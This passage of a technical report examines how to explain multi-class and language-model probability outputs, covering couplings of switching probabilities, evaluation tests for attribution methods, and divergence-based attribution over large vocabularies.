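$$\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}$$

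For the running example, this limit is 0.46. Using Gumbel noise can therefore overestimate how often a feature has to change the label, but by at most a factor of two.

No other sampler with shared noise can remove the excess for every pair of vectors. Lorberbom and colleagues prove this with the vectors (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½) over labels A, B and C. Suppose a sampler did remove the excess for every pair. A has probability ½ in the first two vectors, so the same half of the noise values must produce A for both. The other half then produces B for the first vector and C for the second. For the third vector, that other half must produce B to agree with the first vector and C to agree with the second. A noise value can produce only one label for each vector, so the sampler cannot exist.

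An analyst could choose a separate maximal coupling for each pair of coalitions instead of a single sampler. A feature's overall importance would then be the average total variation distance, which is 0.40 for X and 0.15 for Y, compared with 0.453 and 0.175 under Gumbel noise. Maximal coupling fixes the probability that the class changes, but not always the probability of each switch between classes, because several maximal couplings exist when two classes lose probability and two others gain it.

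Lorberbom and colleagues draw a different conclusion and train samplers for particular purposes, such as estimating the difference between two average scores with low variance, so that few samples are needed. When each class's score equalled its class number, the variance was 16.5 with independent draws, 14.0 with Gumbel noise and 8.1 with an interval in class order, the lowest possible. When the scores went up and down across the classes, the interval had the highest variance, at 0.91, against 0.50 for Gumbel noise and 0.21 for one of the trained samplers. The goal here is efficient estimation, so a sampler that does well need not give a better explanation.

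### Ordered classes

Gumbel noise treats all pairs of classes alike, which is a drawback when the classes have an order. Haugh and Singal describe a treatment that changes the probabilities of a bad, better or best outcome from (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) to (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Doctors may know that the treatment never makes a patient worse, but stability still allows a switch from "better" to "bad", because the probability of "better" falls by a third while that of "bad" stays the same. Under Gumbel noise, about 6 per cent of the patients with a "better" outcome would switch to "bad". Dividing an interval in the order bad, better, best moves labels only from "better" to "best".

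If A, B and C are the three diagnoses in the Alzheimer's data, ordered by severity, the interval in the order A, B, C moves labels only to the next stage. This fits the idea that a feature raises a severity score, which crosses one threshold after another. So the sampler that changes the most labels in the first table may be the most natural choice for these classes.

Sinnott, Karimi and Kohandel (2026), in *Probabilistic Counterfactual Inference for Discrete Outcomes in Gaussian-Process Causal Models*, tested what happens when the coupling does not match the system. They built artificial systems with known rules so they could compute how each outcome would have changed, then fitted models to 500 examples from each system and measured errors as total variation distances. In two cases, thresholds on a score determined the true classes.

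| System with ordered classes | Coupling | Error in the class probabilities | Error in the predicted switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs that interact | Gumbel | 0.078 | 0.231 |
| Two inputs that interact | Ordered | 0.045 | 0.068 |
| First step of a chain | Gumbel | 0.037 | 0.274 |
| First step of a chain | Ordered | 0.027 | 0.045 |

The models with Gumbel noise predicted the class probabilities fairly well but the switches badly. As the training set grew from 100 to 1,000 examples, the error in the switches levelled off between 0.21 and 0.24. In the system with two inputs, supplying the true class probabilities removed only about a tenth of the error due to the wrong coupling. With two classes, where the two couplings coincide, the choice of coupling made almost no difference.

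The opposite mistake, imposing an order on unordered classes, was easier to detect. When Sinnott and colleagues did this, the error in the class probabilities rose from 0.030 to 0.184. They conclude that the type of class should determine the coupling, because the right one cannot be identified from a good fit. This is a sensible rule for choosing between the two, but it does not make Gumbel noise the only option for unordered classes. Sinnott and colleagues describe Gumbel noise as the coupling characterised by stability, but Haugh and Singal found other stable samplers.

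### What can be reported without choosing a sampler

An alternative is to report the range of switching probabilities over all couplings. The probability of a switch from class $s$ to class $r$ always lies between

$$\max(0,\; p_s + p'_r - 1) \quad \text{and} \quad \min(p_s,\; p'_r)$$

The probability of switching from A to C can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. The probability that the label changes at all lies between 0.3, the total variation distance, and 1. A coupling that changes every label moves 0.4 from A to C, 0.1 from A to B, 0.2 from B to A, 0.1 from B to C and 0.2 from C to B. This coupling is consistent with the two vectors, although it is a strange description of the feature's effect.

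Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, compute such ranges for sequences of decisions, such as those made in treating a patient. They warn that without further assumptions the ranges are often too wide to be useful, so they assume stability and counterfactual monotonicity. Under monotonicity, observing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the alternative scenario, and an outcome that was possible but did not occur cannot become more likely.

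Gumbel noise can violate the second condition. In one of their examples, the probabilities of three outcomes change from (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) to (0.4, 0, 0.6). Under Gumbel noise, cases that had the middle outcome switch to the third with probability 0.65, higher than the third outcome's overall probability of 0.6. The probability of this switch must be exactly 0.6 if both conditions hold, but could be anything from 0 to 1 without assumptions.

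For switching probabilities, monotonicity means that no switch between two classes can be more likely than it would be with independent draws. In the running example, independent draws would move 0.25 of the labels from A to C and 0.15 each from A to B and from B to C. Together with stability, these limits leave a much narrower range of possible values.

| Assumption | A to C | Any change |
|---|---|---|
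| None | 0 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 1 |
| Stability | 0 to 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.60 |
| Stability and monotonicity | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.35 to 0.45 |
| Gumbel noise | 0.231 | 0.369 |

Monotonicity excludes both interval samplers here, including the one that changes the fewest labels. That sampler switches 60 per cent of the labels in A to C (0.3 out of 0.5), although C's probability with the feature is only 50 per cent. A sampler that changes as few labels as possible can therefore violate monotonicity, and neither property follows from the model's output.

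The ranges can also show which conclusions do not depend on the choice of coupling. If each pair of coalitions may have its own coupling, the limits for a feature's overall importance are the averages of the limits for its coalitions. Without assumptions, X changes the label with probability 0.40 to 1 and Y with probability 0.15 to 0.95, so we cannot tell which matters more. Assuming only stability, the ranges shrink to 0.40 to 0.70 for X and 0.15 to 0.25 for Y. X then ranks first under every stable coupling, although its most probable switch is still uncertain.

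### When the sampler is part of the system

Software that generates text from a language model uses a particular sampler. An engineer who has the code and the random seed can remove a feature and rerun the model with the same noise. If the rerun uses each random number at the same step as the original run, it shows what the system would have produced without the feature. The switching probabilities are then facts about that system, and no one needs to assume Gumbel noise.

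Franceschi and colleagues advise resetting the seed when a model returns only samples. The results of that experiment depend on the software's sampler, while their formula assumes Gumbel noise. If the software divides an interval in the order A, B, C, the experiment finds no switches from A to C in the running example, while the formula gives 0.231. Reordering the list of classes can then change the experiment's result to 0.30 without changing any probability the model outputs.

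Someone who has only the generated text, without the noise used to produce it, must again assume which sampler was used. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* starts from existing text and infers which Gumbel noise could have produced it. The paper also reports a comparison by Chatzi and colleagues, in which Gumbel noise kept alternative texts closer to the originals than an interval sampler did. This favors Gumbel noise when the aim is to change little, but it does not show which kind of noise produced a given text.

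When a diagnostic classifier reports only probabilities, the sampler is always the analyst's choice, and Lorberbom and colleagues accept that no experiment can confirm or reject that choice. A court faces a different kind of question in an example by Haugh and Singal, where it asks whether a patient who died of breast cancer would have lived if the insurer had paid for her scans. She either would or would not have lived, even if nobody can observe which. But whether a classifier's label would have moved from A to C has no answer until someone specifies how to draw the label. An analyst who reports 0.231 for this switch should therefore name Gumbel noise as an assumption and give the range alongside the number.

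## Which tests favour which explanation

Researchers usually test an explanation by keeping or removing the features it ranks highest and recording how the model's output changes. When a model has several classes, they must also decide which part of the output to record. A method tends to do well when the test records the quantity the method was built to explain.

### The inclusion curve

Jethani and colleagues compared ten methods by how well their top-ranked features alone predict the true label. For each test input, they kept the top n per cent of features, masked the rest, and recorded the log-probability that a model gave to the true label. The average over all test inputs is one point on the inclusion curve, which runs from n = 0 to n = 100. A method's score is the area under this curve. Scores are negative because log-probabilities are, and scores closer to zero are better.

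An ordinary classifier isn't trained on masked inputs, so it may do badly on them because they differ from its training data, not because they lack information. One remedy is to retrain the classifier on the features that each explanation method keeps, but this takes a training run for every method, and the new classifier can learn to predict the label from the positions of the missing features. Jethani and colleagues instead trained one surrogate model on randomly masked inputs and used it to score every method.

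They prove that, among methods that do not see the true label, the one with the best possible score is distribution-aware. If the labels follow the full prediction $p(N)$, the average log-likelihood from the features in $S$ alone is

$$\sum_k p_k(N) \log p_k(S) = -H(p(N)) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(N) \,\|\, p(S)\bigr)$$

The entropy term is the same whichever features the explanation keeps, so the best explanation has the smallest divergence, averaged over all values of n. In the example with features X and Y, the full prediction is (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), and the average log-likelihood with both features is −0.898. It falls to −0.938 with only X and −1.681 with only Y. These drops of 0.040 and 0.783 equal the divergences given earlier.

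The test thus measures what SHAP-KL was designed to preserve. SHAP-KL may still not score best, because it averages over all coalitions, while the inclusion curve uses only the coalitions that a single ranking produces. There may also be no ranking that is best at every coalition size. Jethani and colleagues give an example with three features. The third alone predicts the label almost perfectly, while the first two predict it perfectly together but poorly apart. The third is therefore the best single feature, but the first two are the best pair.

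### Results on clinical data

The comparison covered three medical tasks.

| Data | Task | Classes | Test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiograms (ECGs) | Detect a conduction fault called right bundle branch block | 2 | 2,163 |
| Photographs of retinas | Grade diabetic eye disease | 5 | 2,500 |
| Discharge summaries | Predict readmission within 30 days | 2 | 584 |

Three of the class-dependent methods have not been described yet in this report. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs for altered copies of the input. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. SHAP-S is SHAP with a surrogate model in place of the original classifier.

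Jethani and colleagues first used the class-dependent methods to explain the true label. On all three datasets, many of these methods scored better with part of the input than with all of it. Label leakage would produce this result, but so would a surrogate that predicts better from fewer features. SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL cannot leak the true label on average, so their scores indicate the size of the second effect. Each scored slightly above the full input on one dataset, by less than the class-dependent methods did, so leakage probably explains most of the class-dependent methods' excess.

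In the main comparison, the class-dependent methods explained the predicted class instead.

| Method | Type | ECGs | Retinas | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP-KL | Distribution-aware | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| REAL-X | Distribution-aware | −0.068 | −1.879 | – |
| SHAP-KL | Distribution-aware | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| FastSHAP | Class-dependent | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| Grad-CAM | Class-dependent | −0.069 | −1.988 | – |
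| Integrated Gradients | Class-dependent | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |
| LIME | Class-dependent | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
| SHAP | Class-dependent | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |
| SHAP-S | Class-dependent | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| SmoothGrad | Class-dependent | −0.130 | −1.718 | −0.634 |

Grad-CAM does not apply to the text model, and REAL-X failed to train on the summaries. On average, the distribution-aware methods scored better on the ECGs and retinas, and the class-dependent methods scored better on the summaries. But the type of method explains only part of the variation. On the ECGs, Grad-CAM nearly tied with REAL-X for first place. On the retinas, the best distribution-aware method came first and the worst came second to last.

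Two pairs of methods isolate the effect of the payoff. SHAP-KL differs from SHAP-S mainly in using the KL divergence instead of a class probability, and FastSHAP-KL differs from FastSHAP in the same way. On the ECGs, the KL version did better in both pairs. On the summaries, it did slightly worse in both, with overlapping 95 per cent confidence intervals. On the retinas, the gain was large for FastSHAP-KL but small for SHAP-KL, again with overlapping intervals. Part of FastSHAP-KL's gain may therefore come from easier training, as its network learns one score per image region instead of five.

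The ECG and summary tasks have only two classes, so their results cannot show any benefit from keeping the rest of the distribution. Any advantage on those tasks must come from aiming at the final probability instead of pushing the predicted class's probability as high as possible. An additional test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, gives better evidence for the case of several classes. On 5,000 test images, SHAP-KL scored −1.008 and SHAP-S scored −1.461.

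The retinal scores warrant some caution because the test set contained equal numbers of all five grades, although 73.5 per cent of the original photographs show normal eyes. If the surrogate learned from the original mix, its predictions do not match the label frequencies in the test set, and the proof no longer applies exactly. A model that ignored the photographs and gave every grade a probability of 20 per cent would score −1.609, better than five of the ten methods.

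The comparison also ranks features by their signed scores, so evidence against the predicted class comes last. It does not include the obvious alternative of ranking class-dependent scores by absolute size. Jethani and colleagues say it is unclear which type of method to prefer for explaining a predicted class. They advise users to draw an inclusion curve for their own model, and they leave open how to test an explanation of one specific class.

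### Feature rankings on Iris

There is much less evidence for switching probabilities. In the Iris comparison by Franceschi and colleagues, overall importance and summed absolute Shapley values ranked different features first for roughly 27 per cent of the training examples, and their full rankings differed for many more. Nobody knows which ranking is right, so the comparison can't show which method is more accurate. The four Iris features can be ranked in 24 orders, and a swap between the two least important features counts as a different full ranking.

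The two scores can disagree even on a single coalition. Suppose one feature changes the output from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), as in the running example, and another changes it to (0.19, 0.61, 0.20). The second feature ranks higher by the sum of absolute changes (0.62 against 0.60), but the first ranks higher by the probability of changing the label under Gumbel noise (0.369 against 0.357).

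### Removing pixels from two images

Franceschi and colleagues also tested whether switching probabilities find the pixels that separate two classes. They used one handwritten 8 from MNIST, a collection of digits, and one ImageNet picture of a desktop computer that the network had labelled "monitor". For a class $c_1$ and an alternative $c_2$, they turned pixels or small patches black in three different orders, starting with the highest value of

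- the probability of a switch from $c_2$ to $c_1$,
- the Shapley value for $c_1$,
- minus the Shapley value for $c_2$.

The first order lowered the probability of $c_1$ and raised that of $c_2$. The other two generally did so more slowly or changed only one of the probabilities. Franceschi and colleagues present the results as curves, without a summary score.

Two images are far too few to support a general conclusion. Repeating the estimates five times gave almost identical values, which shows only that the estimates are precise for those images. The test also favours the first order by design, because the criterion is whether probability moves between two named classes, and only the first order uses information about both.

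The missing competitor is the difference between the two Shapley values. Suppose that adding each of three groups of pixels to an image changes the probabilities as follows:

| Group | Digit 8 | Digit 3 | Digit 5 | 8 minus 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Second | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Third | 0 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

Ranking by the score for 8 starts with the first group, whose removal lowers 8 without raising 3. Ranking by the negative of the score for 3 starts with the third group, whose removal raises 3 without lowering 8. Ranking by the score for 8 minus the score for 3 starts with the second group, whose removal does both. Ordinary per-class scores might therefore have done as well as switching probabilities in this test.

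The replacement colour also matters, because the background of an MNIST digit is already black. Replacing a background pixel with black changes nothing, so every method gives it a score of zero. The scores can therefore reflect the strokes that distinguish an 8 from a 3, but not the gaps that distinguish a 3 from an 8.

Franceschi and colleagues show a few more example images but report no measurements for them. For a photograph of a cat, the switches from "fox squirrel" to "Egyptian cat" highlight the ears and tail, while those from "plastic bag" highlight a paw. In another photograph, the network classified a confectionery as a shoe shop, and the highlighted regions suggest that it mistook bottles for shoes. Such images can help someone form a hypothesis about an error, but a heatmap can look plausible and still be wrong.

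### Income and chest X-rays

Franceschi and colleagues used the Adult income dataset to test a different advantage, detecting a feature whose effects cancel. They trained a random forest to predict whether people have a high income, and explained its prediction for one misclassified person. Removed features took their values from a correctly classified person. The Shapley value for race was close to zero, but the variance of its switches was not. With two classes, a feature can switch the label in only one direction within a coalition. A mean near zero and a clearly positive variance therefore imply that race raised the probability of a high income in some coalitions and lowered it in others.

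Franceschi and colleagues then checked whether the forest relies on race across the test set. The true positive rate, the share of actual positive cases that a classifier finds, was 46.1 per cent for Black people and 60.7 per cent for white people. Changing only the recorded race moved these rates to 53.8 and 57.3 per cent, so the gap shrank from 14.6 to 3.5 percentage points. Race therefore affects the forest's predictions, but the Shapley value of race for this one person would not have shown that.

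Finding this effect may not have required a distributional value. For a two-class model, the average absolute size of a feature's marginal contributions equals the probability that the feature switches the label, so a small change to ordinary Shapley software would have revealed the same effect. The study also includes no check of whether low-variance features have little effect on the test set, so we cannot tell how reliably the variance separates features that matter from those that do not.

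The earlier study of chest X-rays by Franceschi and colleagues consists of three example scenarios in which a classifier detects pneumonia and distinguishes its subtypes. The scenarios illustrate how to read switching probabilities in medicine, where a doctor may care whether the model confuses two types of pneumonia or misses the disease. Three scenarios cannot establish whether doctors would make better decisions with this information.

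### Reproducing the class-contrastive gradients

Wang and Wang's weighted contrast has stronger support, because Eriksson and colleagues repeated the experiments with their own code. Their first test, on nine ImageNet networks, changed every pixel slightly in the direction given by an explanation. As in the original paper, following the weighted or max contrast raised the target class's probability and the networks' accuracy, while following the logit gradient or the mean contrast raised the target's logit. To reproduce these results, Eriksson and colleagues had to correct an equation and limit the change in each pixel to 0.003, instead of the 0.001 stated in the original paper.

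Calculus predicts most of this result. If no pixel $x_i$ may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the change in any output $f$ is approximately

$$\sum_i \delta_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}, \qquad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

This sum is largest when every $\delta_i$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as the derivative. For small enough changes, no explanation can therefore raise a probability faster than that probability's gradient. The weighted contrast is proportional to this gradient, so no explanation does better when the test measures the rise in probability. For the same reason, no explanation does better than the logit's gradient when the test measures the rise in the logit.

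Eriksson and colleagues make a similar criticism of all the results in the original paper. They point out that every test measures success by the class probability, so it seems obvious that starting from the probability will beat starting from the logit.

The experiment on 200 bird species is more informative because removing whole regions is a large enough change that calculus alone does not determine the result. Eriksson and colleagues again kept only the regions that favoured the runner-up species, or only those that counted against it, and altered the same number of pixels for both versions of the Grad-CAM heatmap. Before any removal, the runner-up had 28.8 per cent of the two leading species' combined probability.

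| Replacement for the removed regions | Favourable regions kept: logit | Favourable regions kept: weighted | Unfavourable regions kept: logit | Unfavourable regions kept: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 46.1% | 75.9% | 40.2% | 19.9% |
| Zeros | 46.9% | 76.1% | 41.4% | 22.6% |
| Average colour | 46.8% | 75.9% | 40.6% | 21.4% |

In images where the runner-up had a probability above 10 per cent, the weighted contrast moved its share much further in the expected direction than the logit did, whichever replacement Eriksson and colleagues used. On the other images, keeping the regions that favoured the top species left that species' share at about 98 per cent with either method. Keeping the unfavourable regions lowered it to 44 per cent with the logit and 35 per cent with the weighted contrast. The choice of method therefore matters most when the model gives the runner-up a substantial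 probability.

Wang and Wang reported that ordinary heatmaps contain more positive than negative area, but when Eriksson and colleagues repeated the work, they found the opposite in every image they selected. They suspect that the two groups drew the heatmaps differently, but the original paper does not describe how its heatmaps were drawn. The method also gave uneven results on other kinds of network. On vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, most Grad-CAM heatmaps bore no relation to the picture, although a method that follows the network's attention weights gave clearer results.

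### Tests that disagree about the same explanations

The same set of explanations can score differently depending on the test and the class. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) scores explanation methods by altering the parts of a time series that each method ranks highest and lowest, then comparing how much each change degrades the prediction. In a case study with two classes, Integrated Gradients scored well on inputs from one class and close to zero on inputs from the other. Some other methods had mostly negative scores on the class where Integrated Gradients did well. A method's average score therefore depends on the mix of classes in the test set.

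*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) repeated this kind of test on eight artificial datasets, in which the researchers had planted the features that separate the classes and so knew the right answer. The explanations scored better for class 1 on seven of the datasets when compared with the planted features, but better for class 0 on six when tested by altering the inputs. Because the two tests often gave opposite results for the same explanations, a researcher who picks the test afterwards has considerable freedom to choose the result.

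Some tests give one type of explanation the worst possible score by definition. *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI* (2025) measures "contrastivity", the KL divergence between the importance of each word for one class and its importance for another. SHAP-KL gives each word a single score that doesn't depend on the class, so its contrastivity is always zero. The inclusion curve has the opposite bias, because the best possible method on it is distribution-aware.

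Contrastivity can also fail for per-class methods. The formula requires importance values that are positive and sum to one, but Shapley values can be negative. Taking absolute values would make the lists for two opposite classes identical, so contrastivity would be zero even though the explanations point in opposite directions.

### Studies with people

None of these experiments tests whether the explanations help people. Jethani and colleagues leave the effect of misleading highlights on human decisions to future work, and Franceschi and colleagues support contrasts by citing the view that people naturally reason in contrasts. A brief search found no study in which people compared explanations of one class, a contrast and a full distribution. The closest studies compare contrasts with explanations of a single decision.

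In *Leveraging Latent Features for Local Explanations* (2019), workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged explanations of classifiers for photographs of faces. Each worker completed 24 trials, seeing one explanation and then a second. Some workers started with LIME or Grad-CAM, and others started with a contrastive explanation. They reported that the second explanation added more to their understanding when it was the contrastive one. These ratings measure perceived usefulness, and people can rate an explanation highly without learning anything true about the model.

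*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) examines a more demanding outcome, people's own skill at making decisions. It reports that this skill can improve when explanations contrast the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made. This supports choosing the alternative class to suit the reader, but does not show whether to compute the contrast from logits, probabilities or switches.

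*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) studies agents that learn by trial and error, but its design would also suit classifiers. It compares complete explanations of an agent's behaviour with contrastive ones, first at equal length and then at different lengths, and measures how long participants take to complete a task. Controlling for length also matters for probability vectors, because a full list of class scores contains more information than a single contrast but takes longer to read.

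### What a fair test would require

A brief search also found no comparison from 2025 or 2026 that included several of the main approaches to explaining a probability vector. Such a comparison would need one classifier, one rule for removing features and several questions that the researchers choose before seeing any results. The example with X and Y shows why a single question is not enough.

| Question | X alone | Y alone | Better feature |
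|---|---|---|---|
| How far is the full prediction from this one? (KL divergence) | 0.040 | 0.783 | X |
| How probable is B? | 0.3 | 0.5 | Y |
| How far is C ahead of A? | +0.3 | −0.3 | X |

The KL scores are 0.621 for X and −0.122 for Y, which ranks the features correctly for the first question but wrongly for B. The Shapley values for B are −0.1 for X and +0.1 for Y, so they favour Y. For the last question, the contrast between C and A gives scores of +0.7 for X and +0.1 for Y, which correctly favour X. We should expect a method to do well on the question it was built for, so it is more useful to know how much worse it does on the others.

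The classifier should have at least three classes, because most of the methods differ little with two. The test set should include both close and confident decisions, with results reported separately, because the bird experiment gave different answers for the two groups. The methods compared should include Shapley compositions and the difference between two per-class scores, since none of the experiments above included either.

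A test should remove features by the same rule used to produce the explanations. In the clinical comparison, SHAP replaced missing features with a fixed value, while the test used a surrogate. This mismatch seems to have mattered little, because SHAP-S, which also used a surrogate for its explanations, scored within 0.025 of SHAP on every dataset. It could matter more elsewhere, and repeating the whole test with a second removal rule would show whether the ranking of methods stays the same.

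For questions about switches, the researchers also have to choose the sampler or coupling in advance. A method that assumes Gumbel noise has an advantage if the test assumes it too.

Researchers could also run the test with people. Participants would see only the highlighted features, with the same number highlighted for each explanation. They would then estimate the model's probability for each class, or say which of two diagnoses the model gives the higher probability. The researchers could compare these answers with the model's actual output, instead of asking participants which explanation they liked.

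## Thousands of classes and sequences of outputs

With three classes, a label can switch from one class to another in only six ways, so a reader can study them all. Image classifiers can have 1,000 classes, and language models choose each token (a word or word fragment) from tens of thousands. With that many classes, methods differ greatly in how much they report for each feature.

| Number of classes | KL score | Per-class scores | Possible switches, including "no change" |
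|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 10 (handwritten digits) | 1 | 10 | 91 |
| 1,000 (ImageNet) | 1 | 1,000 | 999,001 |
| 50,257 (GPT-2) | 1 | 50,257 | about 2.5 billion |

A Shapley composition also has one number per class. At four bytes per number, a full list of switches for GPT-2 takes about 10 gigabytes for each feature.

Software does not have to fill in the whole list. With Gumbel noise, a closed formula gives every switching probability for one coalition from three lists with one number per class: the probabilities without the feature, the probabilities with it, and running totals of the terms $c_k$. Once the classes are sorted, Franceschi and colleagues compute these totals in time proportional to the number of classes. A program could store the three lists for 1,000 sampled coalitions, about 150 million numbers for GPT-2, and compute the probability of any particular switch when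 needed. The probability that the label changes at all takes even less computation, because it requires only the probability of staying in each class.

All Shapley methods also have to run the model on coalitions of features. Twenty features form 1,048,576 coalitions whether the model has three classes or 50,257. Each run returns the whole probability vector, so computing Shapley scores for every class takes no more runs than computing them for one. Gradient methods, by contrast, normally need a separate backward pass through the network for each class.

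Franceschi and colleagues argue that the extra computation for switches is small compared with that of visiting exponentially many coalitions. This is true of exact averaging, but their image experiments used 1,000 random samples instead. Sampling fixes the number of model runs, so with a large vocabulary the list of switches can become the bottleneck.

### Shortened lists of classes

For ImageNet, Franceschi and colleagues kept the 25 most probable classes and merged the other 975 into a class called "other". This reduces the number of possible results from 999,001 to 651, but it hides every switch between two merged classes. If B and C in the running example become "other", the probability that the feature changes the label falls from 0.369 to 0.30, because the switches from B to C disappear. If the 25 classes are the most probable ones for the complete image, a class that becomes probable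 only when parts of the image are missing also ends up in "other".

For language models, they kept around 100 continuations, dropped the rest and rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to one. This distorts even the probabilities of switches between the classes that were kept. Dropping B from the running example turns the two vectors into (0.714, 0.286) and (0.286, 0.714), which raises the probability of a switch from A to C from 0.231 to 0.429. Rescaling also hides changes in the total probability of the kept continuations. If each of them becomes twice as probable at the expense of the dropped ones, the rescaled vector stays the same.

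### An early test on GPT-2

Franceschi and colleagues used such a list in 2024 to look for gender stereotypes in two versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They started with the sentences "He works as a" and "She works as a", and had ChatGPT write variants such as "She earns her living by working as a". For each pair of sentences, they calculated how the next word switches when the subject changes from male to female, then averaged over the pairs. The result is not a Shapley value, because each sentence is used alone rather than added to larger and larger coalitions.

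The researchers built the list from words they picked themselves, the most probable continuations under the standard GPT-2, and suggestions from ChatGPT. They removed articles, prepositions and common adjectives, which would otherwise have skewed the distribution.

| | GPT-2 | GPT-2-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Any change | 0.801 | 0.458 |
| Largest switch | Pilot to nurse, 0.295 | Lawyer to nurse, 0.072 |
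| Second largest | Pilot to volunteer, 0.122 | Designer to volunteer, 0.071 |
| Third largest | Manager to designer, 0.119 | Pilot to doctor, 0.065 |

The probability of any change was lower for sentences about where someone wanted to go with friends, at 0.280 for GPT-2 and 0.126 for GPT-2-XL.

Per-class scores would show "pilot" losing probability and "nurse" gaining it. The switches link these two changes, but the link depends on the choice of Gumbel noise. The lower figures for GPT-2-XL do not establish that larger models stereotype less, because part of the list came from the words the smaller model rated most probable, and the rescaling hides how much probability the list covers in each model. The experiment shows that the calculation works on a short list of words, but it provides little evidence about current language models.

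### Scoring the whole next-token distribution

More recent work on language models often uses a divergence, which stays a single number however large the vocabulary. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, study systems that retrieve documents and pass them to a language model along with a question. To find the sentence behind an answer, they remove one sentence at a time and measure the change in the next-token distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This compares two distributions $p$ and $q$ with their average $m$:

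$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

Swapping the two distributions does not change the result, which never exceeds $\log 2$ (0.693 nats, or one bit). In the running example, $m$ is (0.35, 0.3, 0.35) and the divergence is 0.066 nats. Li and colleagues keep the original answer fixed, calculate the divergence at each of its tokens and add up the values.

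An earlier method, ContextCite, instead records how probable the original answer remains after random removals, then fits a linear model to the results. Li and colleagues object that it can need hundreds of model runs and that a linear model can obscure non-linear effects. The Jensen–Shannon divergence also captures shifts in probability among the words the model did not output, which the answer's probability does not measure.

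They avoid the KL divergence because near-zero probabilities can make it extremely large, which makes scores hard to compare across a network's layers. They reject the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, because there is no standard distance between tokens. But without such a distance, all tokens count as equally different.

Their argument against total variation distance is weaker. They point out that it gives the same score to a shift among improbable tokens as to an equal shift away from the top token, although the second does more damage to the answer. The Jensen–Shannon divergence can rank these two changes the wrong way round. Suppose the starting vector is (0.90, 0.05, 0.05):

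| New vector | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| (0.86, 0.09, 0.05) | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) | 0.04 | 0.010 |

The change that leaves the top token alone gets about three times the score.

Li and colleagues tested their method on three sets of questions, using four language models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They checked whether the top-ranked sentence was the one labelled as containing the answer. Accuracy improved by about 10.7 per cent on average over earlier methods, and the method was up to three times as fast. It was also more accurate than alternatives that used other distances. On the dataset with the longest documents, about 94 sentences per question, a version of ContextCite with 32 runs needed less computation but was less accurate. The test does not isolate the benefit of using the full distribution, because ContextCite differs both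 in what it measures and in how it removes sentences. The labels also show where the answer appears, which is not necessarily where the model got it.

Adding up the divergences across an answer's tokens removes the fixed upper limit, because the total can grow with the answer's length. Some published scores are higher than even the answer's length allows. The answer "Amos and Wilfrid Ayre." has 22 characters, so its tokens can contribute at most about 22 bits, but the top sentence scores 41.86. The published examples must use a different scale from the formula. This need not change the ranking of sentences for one answer, but it complicates Li and colleagues' proposal to flag answers as poorly supported when every sentence scores below 0.02 bits. The flag could also fail when two sentences state the same fact, because removing only one of them changes little.

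If the model samples its answer from the full distribution, the sum of the KL divergences at each token is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence between the distributions of complete answers. Li and colleagues do not mention this advantage over the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which lacks the property.

### Which tokens account for the change

A divergence score does not show which tokens' probabilities changed, but a short list of tokens may account for most of the change. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) studied how hints about a user's race, gender or age affect film recommendations. They compared the distributions of the answer's first token with and without the hints. In the high-divergence cases they inspected, 20 tokens, out of vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000, accounted for more than 90 per cent of the Jensen–Shannon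 divergence. Most of the 20 were the opening fragments of titles associated with the hinted group.

This suggests choosing tokens by their share of the divergence instead of their probability. The shares are easy to interpret because no token's contribution to the Jensen–Shannon divergence can be negative. Contributions to the KL divergence can be, as with A's −0.183 in the running example. Twenty tokens and an "other" class leave only 421 possible switches, and a user can look up whether each token gained or lost probability. But the finding comes from selected cases with large changes and a narrow request for film titles. In other settings, a change may be spread over many more tokens.

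Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, return to a single number, the log-likelihood of the model's response. Their score for a token in the prompt is

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(\text{response} \mid \text{full prompt})}{P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt without token } \mu)}$$

To calculate the response's probability "without" a token, the method averages over every token in the vocabulary at that position instead of deleting the original. It weights each token by its probability given the rest of the prompt, including the words that come after it. Suppose two tokens fit equally well, and the response has a probability of 0.6 with the original and 0.2 with the other. The average is 0.4, so the original token's score is $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$. This is conditional replacement in its full form, but calculating it directly requires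 evaluating tens of thousands of alternative prompts for each position, so the vocabulary's size becomes a problem for the input as well as the output.

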